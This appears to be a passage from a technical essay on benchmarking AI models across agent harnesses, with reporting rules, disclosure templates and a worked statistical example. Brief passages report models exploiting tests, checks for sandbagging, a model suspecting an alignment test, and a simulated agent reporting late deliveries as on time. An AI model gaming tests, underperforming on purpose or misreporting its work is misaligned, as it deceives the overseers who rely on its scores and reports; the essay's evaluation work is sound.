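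Even the best harness known gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, OpenAI recommends reporting it as performance under that harness and budget, not as a ceiling. It also recommends reporting the expected cost per success when users can repeat attempts and check the results. An attack that works 2% of the time at $20 an attempt costs about $1,000 per success, which may be cheap for a determined attacker even though the success rate sounds harmless.

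### The product as shipped

Customers use a model through a product, so they need to know how well the product works. Epoch AI's writers think assessing the frontier of AI capabilities requires testing leading products such as Claude Code. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, the interface users are likely to rely on. After the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, it also recommended that people comparing models rely on tests that use the same settings as ChatGPT and Codex.

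A product's score doesn't show how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the harness. Some people answer that it makes no sense to separate the two, since nobody deploys a model without a harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree about deployment, but reply that people also read benchmark scores as rankings of models, and that an evaluator has to isolate the model's contribution to support that use. Someone choosing between two coding products can ignore the distinction, but it matters to a company that plans to put a model into its own software, because the company won't be using the vendor's harness.

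Because product harnesses change, an evaluator should at least record the version and the date. When the setup changes, it is safest to retest older models. METR did this when it moved its time-horizon tests to new software and added tasks, so the new figures didn't mix model progress with changes in the test.

### Several harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider only two designs valid for comparing models on long tasks. The evaluator either uses one fixed, disclosed harness for all models or varies the harness systematically and reports how the results change. They demonstrated the second design with three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard. Each model attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness does not retry failed tool calls, the improved one adds retries and a compressed record, and the full one also checks the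 model's work and can return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |

A different model leads under each of the three harnesses. The best argument for using more than one is that an evaluator who chose only one would have published a ranking that the other two contradict.

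The evidence for real reversals is weaker than it looks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and found that the order changed in six of nine comparisons. Six is the most possible with three models and three harnesses. If the models were equally good in every harness, chance would produce six changes about 47% of the time. The models' leads over each other are between 0.5 and 2.5 points, well within the noise on 100 tasks. The results do show that the full harness is better than the minimal one, because all three models scored at least 8.5 points higher with it.

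Critics can also object to the cost and to the choice of harnesses. Cost depends on the benchmark. Model fees for the final results in the grid came to about $216, while a single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000. The choice of harnesses is harder to defend, since an evaluator can make the spread look large by including a poor harness or small by picking three similar ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled measure of how different two harnesses are. In controlled comparisons, evaluators can partly address this by following OpenAI's guidance and choosing a fixed set of standard harnesses in advance, each good enough to draw out reasonable performance.

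Which of the four approaches to use therefore depends on the claim. A common harness suits a limited claim about models under shared conditions, the best harness suits a claim about capability, and testing the shipped product suits a decision about what to buy. A claim that one model is better than another in general needs several harnesses. Hardy and colleagues give the statistical reason, which is that adding tasks can't remove an advantage that a model has only in one harness.

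### Publishing a standard score and a native score

When a full grid costs too much, the evaluator can run each model twice, once in a standard harness and once in its native harness (the one its developer recommends). ARC Prize does something similar, reporting Standard and Provider Adapter results under separate labels.

Scoring each model in two harnesses helps readers check whether the ranking depends on the harness. If the same model leads in both, that is less likely. If the leader changes, as it appears to have done with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which model is better depends on the harness. The gap between a model's two scores also gives a company some idea of how much performance it might lose by moving the model into different software.

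An evaluator could condense the two scores into a sensitivity index

(N − S) / (N + S)

where N is the native score and S the standard one. The index is 0 if the two scores are equal, approaches 1 if the model works only in its native harness, and is negative if it does better in the standard one. For GPT-6.2 Astra it is 0.17.

The index is easy to misread. A rise from 1% to 3% gives 0.5, as does a rise from 30% to 90%, although the first could be noise. The index also isn't a fixed property of the model. For GPT-6 Astra, it is 0.22 at maximum reasoning effort and 0.70 at low effort. Publishing both scores and their difference is clearer. Even then, testing a model in two harnesses doesn't establish how it would do in a third. In the grid from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, GLM-5.1 trailed GPT-5.4 in the minimal and improved harnesses but led in the full one, so a test with only the first two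 would have missed its lead.

### Rules for running and reporting a comparison

The evidence in earlier sections supports most of the usual advice on reporting, but some details are conventions that evaluators could reasonably set differently.

| Rule | What the evidence supports | What is a convention |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim first | The same leaderboard data rank systems reliably and models much less so | How to divide claims into types |
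| Fix conditions and graders before the runs | Choosing among ordinary setups could produce any order of three models | Whether to register the plan publicly |
| Match hint level, budget and seeds | Hints and large budgets help some models more than others | Whether to match tokens, money or time |
| Give paired differences with intervals | Pairing usually reduces the error at no extra cost | The 95% level |
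| Show every condition run | The best of ten equally good harnesses looks about two points too good | What goes in the main text |
| List failed runs and regrading | The treatment of unfinished runs doubled one measured gain | Whether a timeout counts as zero |
| Release the logs | Individual replies exposed a grading bug that the totals had hidden | The format, and what to keep private |

Evaluators should settle on the claim they want to test first, because the other choices depend on it. An evaluator who wants to know which model is better for a novice should give no hints, whereas one who wants to imitate an experienced user might give a page of them. The claim "Model B delivers more orders than Model A in the same harness, without local advice" is specific enough to test, while "Model B is better at logistics" doesn't specify whether the models get hints.

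Fixing the conditions in advance includes deciding which runs to exclude, which grader to use for the main result and when to stop collecting data. Evaluators will still find faults after the runs begin, and they should correct each fault for every system, repeat or regrade the affected runs, and report the results from before and after the correction. A correction can change the result substantially. METR's first analysis of GPT-5.4 gave a time horizon of about 13 hours, which fell to about six after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from exploiting the test.

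Evaluators who match budgets must choose a unit, because equal numbers of tokens can have different prices. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues moved Kimi K2.6 from the minimal harness to the improved one, the model used 28% fewer tokens, but the cost rose from $24 to $30. For GPT-5.4, the same change reduced both token use and cost. Evaluators should match the resource that limits the user the claim is about, such as money for a company or time for an emergency service, and also report the other quantities.

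If a benchmark uses seeds, the evaluator should run every condition on the same ones. If the tasks are fixed, as in SWE-bench Verified, the evaluator should pair the results by task. In both cases, the report should give the number of independent tasks or seeds as well as the number of runs.

"Every condition" means every one that could have produced the headline result, including harnesses that the evaluator tried and dropped. The main table doesn't need to include every early debugging run, but readers should know how many setups the evaluator tried before the final one. ARC Prize follows a version of this rule for reasoning effort. If repeated timeouts prevent it from completing a setting, it reports that the result is missing and explains why.

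Publishing every transcript would reveal the tasks to future models, and some transcripts contain instructions for cyberattacks. An evaluator can instead release logs for a public portion of the tasks and let an outside auditor read the rest. ARC Prize publishes replays of individual games, its testing code and its model configurations, and asks providers not to retain data from the semi-private set.

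### How existing templates compare

OpenAI's guidance and the Harness Card, a disclosure form that Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose, both appeared in 2026. ARC Prize's testing policy applies to its own benchmarks. None of the three covers everything in the table of rules.

| Item | OpenAI's guidance | Harness Card | ARC Prize's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Yes | No | Explained for its two harnesses |
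| Tools and harness | Yes | Yes, in the most detail | Yes, in public code |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | Steps and time | Cost |
| Hint level and seeds | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Error intervals | Not listed | Not on the card | No, one run only |
| Cheating and contamination | Yes | Not listed | Private tasks and a check for overfitting |
| Logs | Supporting evidence | Lists what the harness records | Replays |

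The Harness Card divides the harness into seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. For context alone, the evaluator states the maximum length, how material is ordered, shortened and retrieved, and any persistent memory or caching. Unlike a phrase such as "we used a ReAct agent", this is enough detail to find out why two scores differ. But the card describes only the harness, so even a complete card doesn't show whether a two-point lead is larger than the noise.

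Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend separate statistics for that purpose, including the variance between harnesses, the variance between models and the number of ranking reversals. These would be more useful with an interval for each difference, since the six reversals they found could easily be due to chance. They also recommend partial eta-squared, which compares the interaction with the unexplained variation. They warn that it tends to be too high in small grids.

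OpenAI's list is the strongest on threats to validity. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A reassuring score may not be enough, as one of its examples shows. Apollo Research, a safety lab, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove a capability or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control runs.

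ARC Prize's policy protects independence well but handles uncertainty poorly. An academic panel reviews its methods, sponsors can't delay publication, and people with an interest in a developer take no part in decisions about its models. But ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so readers can't tell how much the score would change on a rerun. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, although all 12 published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost more.

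Official advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science on reruns, tuning and the purpose of a test fits these rules. A good report could describe the claim and the validity checks as OpenAI does, include a Harness Card for each condition, and give the result as paired differences.

### A worked report

Suppose evaluators want to compare two models, A and B, at running a bakery's deliveries in a simulation. An environment seed fixes the day's 20 orders, the addresses and the traffic. Both models use the same harness. Each model attempts each of five seeds six times, three without a hint and three with a page of local advice, which makes 60 runs in total. A program uses the simulator's records to count the orders delivered on time in each run, and the table gives these counts.

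| Seed | A, no hint | B, no hint | A, hint | B, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 10, 12, 11 | 14, 11, 11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 4 | 5, 2, 5 | 9, 7, 8 | 12, 9, 15 |
| 3 | 10, 12, 11 | 8, 10, 6 | 13, 11, 12 | 17, 19, 15 |
| 4 | 3, 6, 3 | 6, 3, 6 | 8, 10, 6 | 8, 10, 12 |
| 5 | 7, 8, 6 | 7, 4, 4 | 9, 9, 12 | 13, 14, 15 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 13.0 |

A second grader, a language model, reads each agent's closing report and estimates the same number. Its mean estimates, in the same order, are 7.4, 8.0, 10.2 and 14.8.

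To compare the models with the hint, the evaluators first average the three runs on each seed. Model B's leads on the five seeds are then 1, 4, 5, 2 and 4 orders, with a mean of 3.2 and a standard error of 0.73. With the t multiplier for five pairs, the 95% interval extends two orders to either side. The same calculation gives the other intervals:

| Model B's lead, in orders | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
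| Program | −1.2 (−3.0 to 0.6) | 3.2 (1.2 to 5.2) |
| Model grader | 0.6 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 4.6 (2.7 to 6.5) |

A misleading summary of these data could read:

> Model B completed 45% more orders than Model A in our delivery simulation (14.8 of 20 compared with 10.2), across 15 runs per model.

Every number in it is correct, but the results come from the hint level and grader that favour Model B most. It doesn't mention the hint or the other grader, and it omits the condition in which Model A scored higher under the program's grading. It gives no interval, and it reports "15 runs" without disclosing that they covered only five different days. The 45% is a relative difference, and the absolute lead is 4.6 orders out of 20.

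A fair summary takes more space:

> The evaluators tested which model delivers more orders on time in the same harness, and whether a page of local advice changes the answer. With the advice, Model B delivered 13.0 of 20 orders and Model A delivered 9.8, a lead of 3.2 for Model B (95% interval 1.2 to 5.2). Without it, Model A delivered 7.0 and Model B delivered 5.8, a difference too small to show which is better (interval for Model B's lead −3.0 to 0.6). The advice helped Model B more than Model A, by 4.4 orders (0.8 to 8.0). Before the first run, the evaluators chose a program that checks delivery records as the main grader. A second grader, a language model that read the agents' reports, put Model B ahead by 4.6 orders with the advice (2.7 to 6.5) and by 0.6 without it (−1.3 to 2.5). Two people checked 50 orders on which the graders disagreed and agreed with the program on 43, most of which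 were late deliveries that Model B had reported as on time. Each model made three runs on each of the same five seeds at each hint level, with at most two million tokens and two hours per run. The intervals treat the five seeds as the independent units. The evaluators repeated one of Model A's runs after their server failed. Two of Model B's runs without the advice reached the time limit and were scored on the orders delivered by then. A courier who had seen neither model's runs wrote the advice. The evaluators tried no other harness, so the models could rank differently in another one. They have published the harness code, the advice, all 60 transcripts, the transcript of the failed run and both sets of grades.
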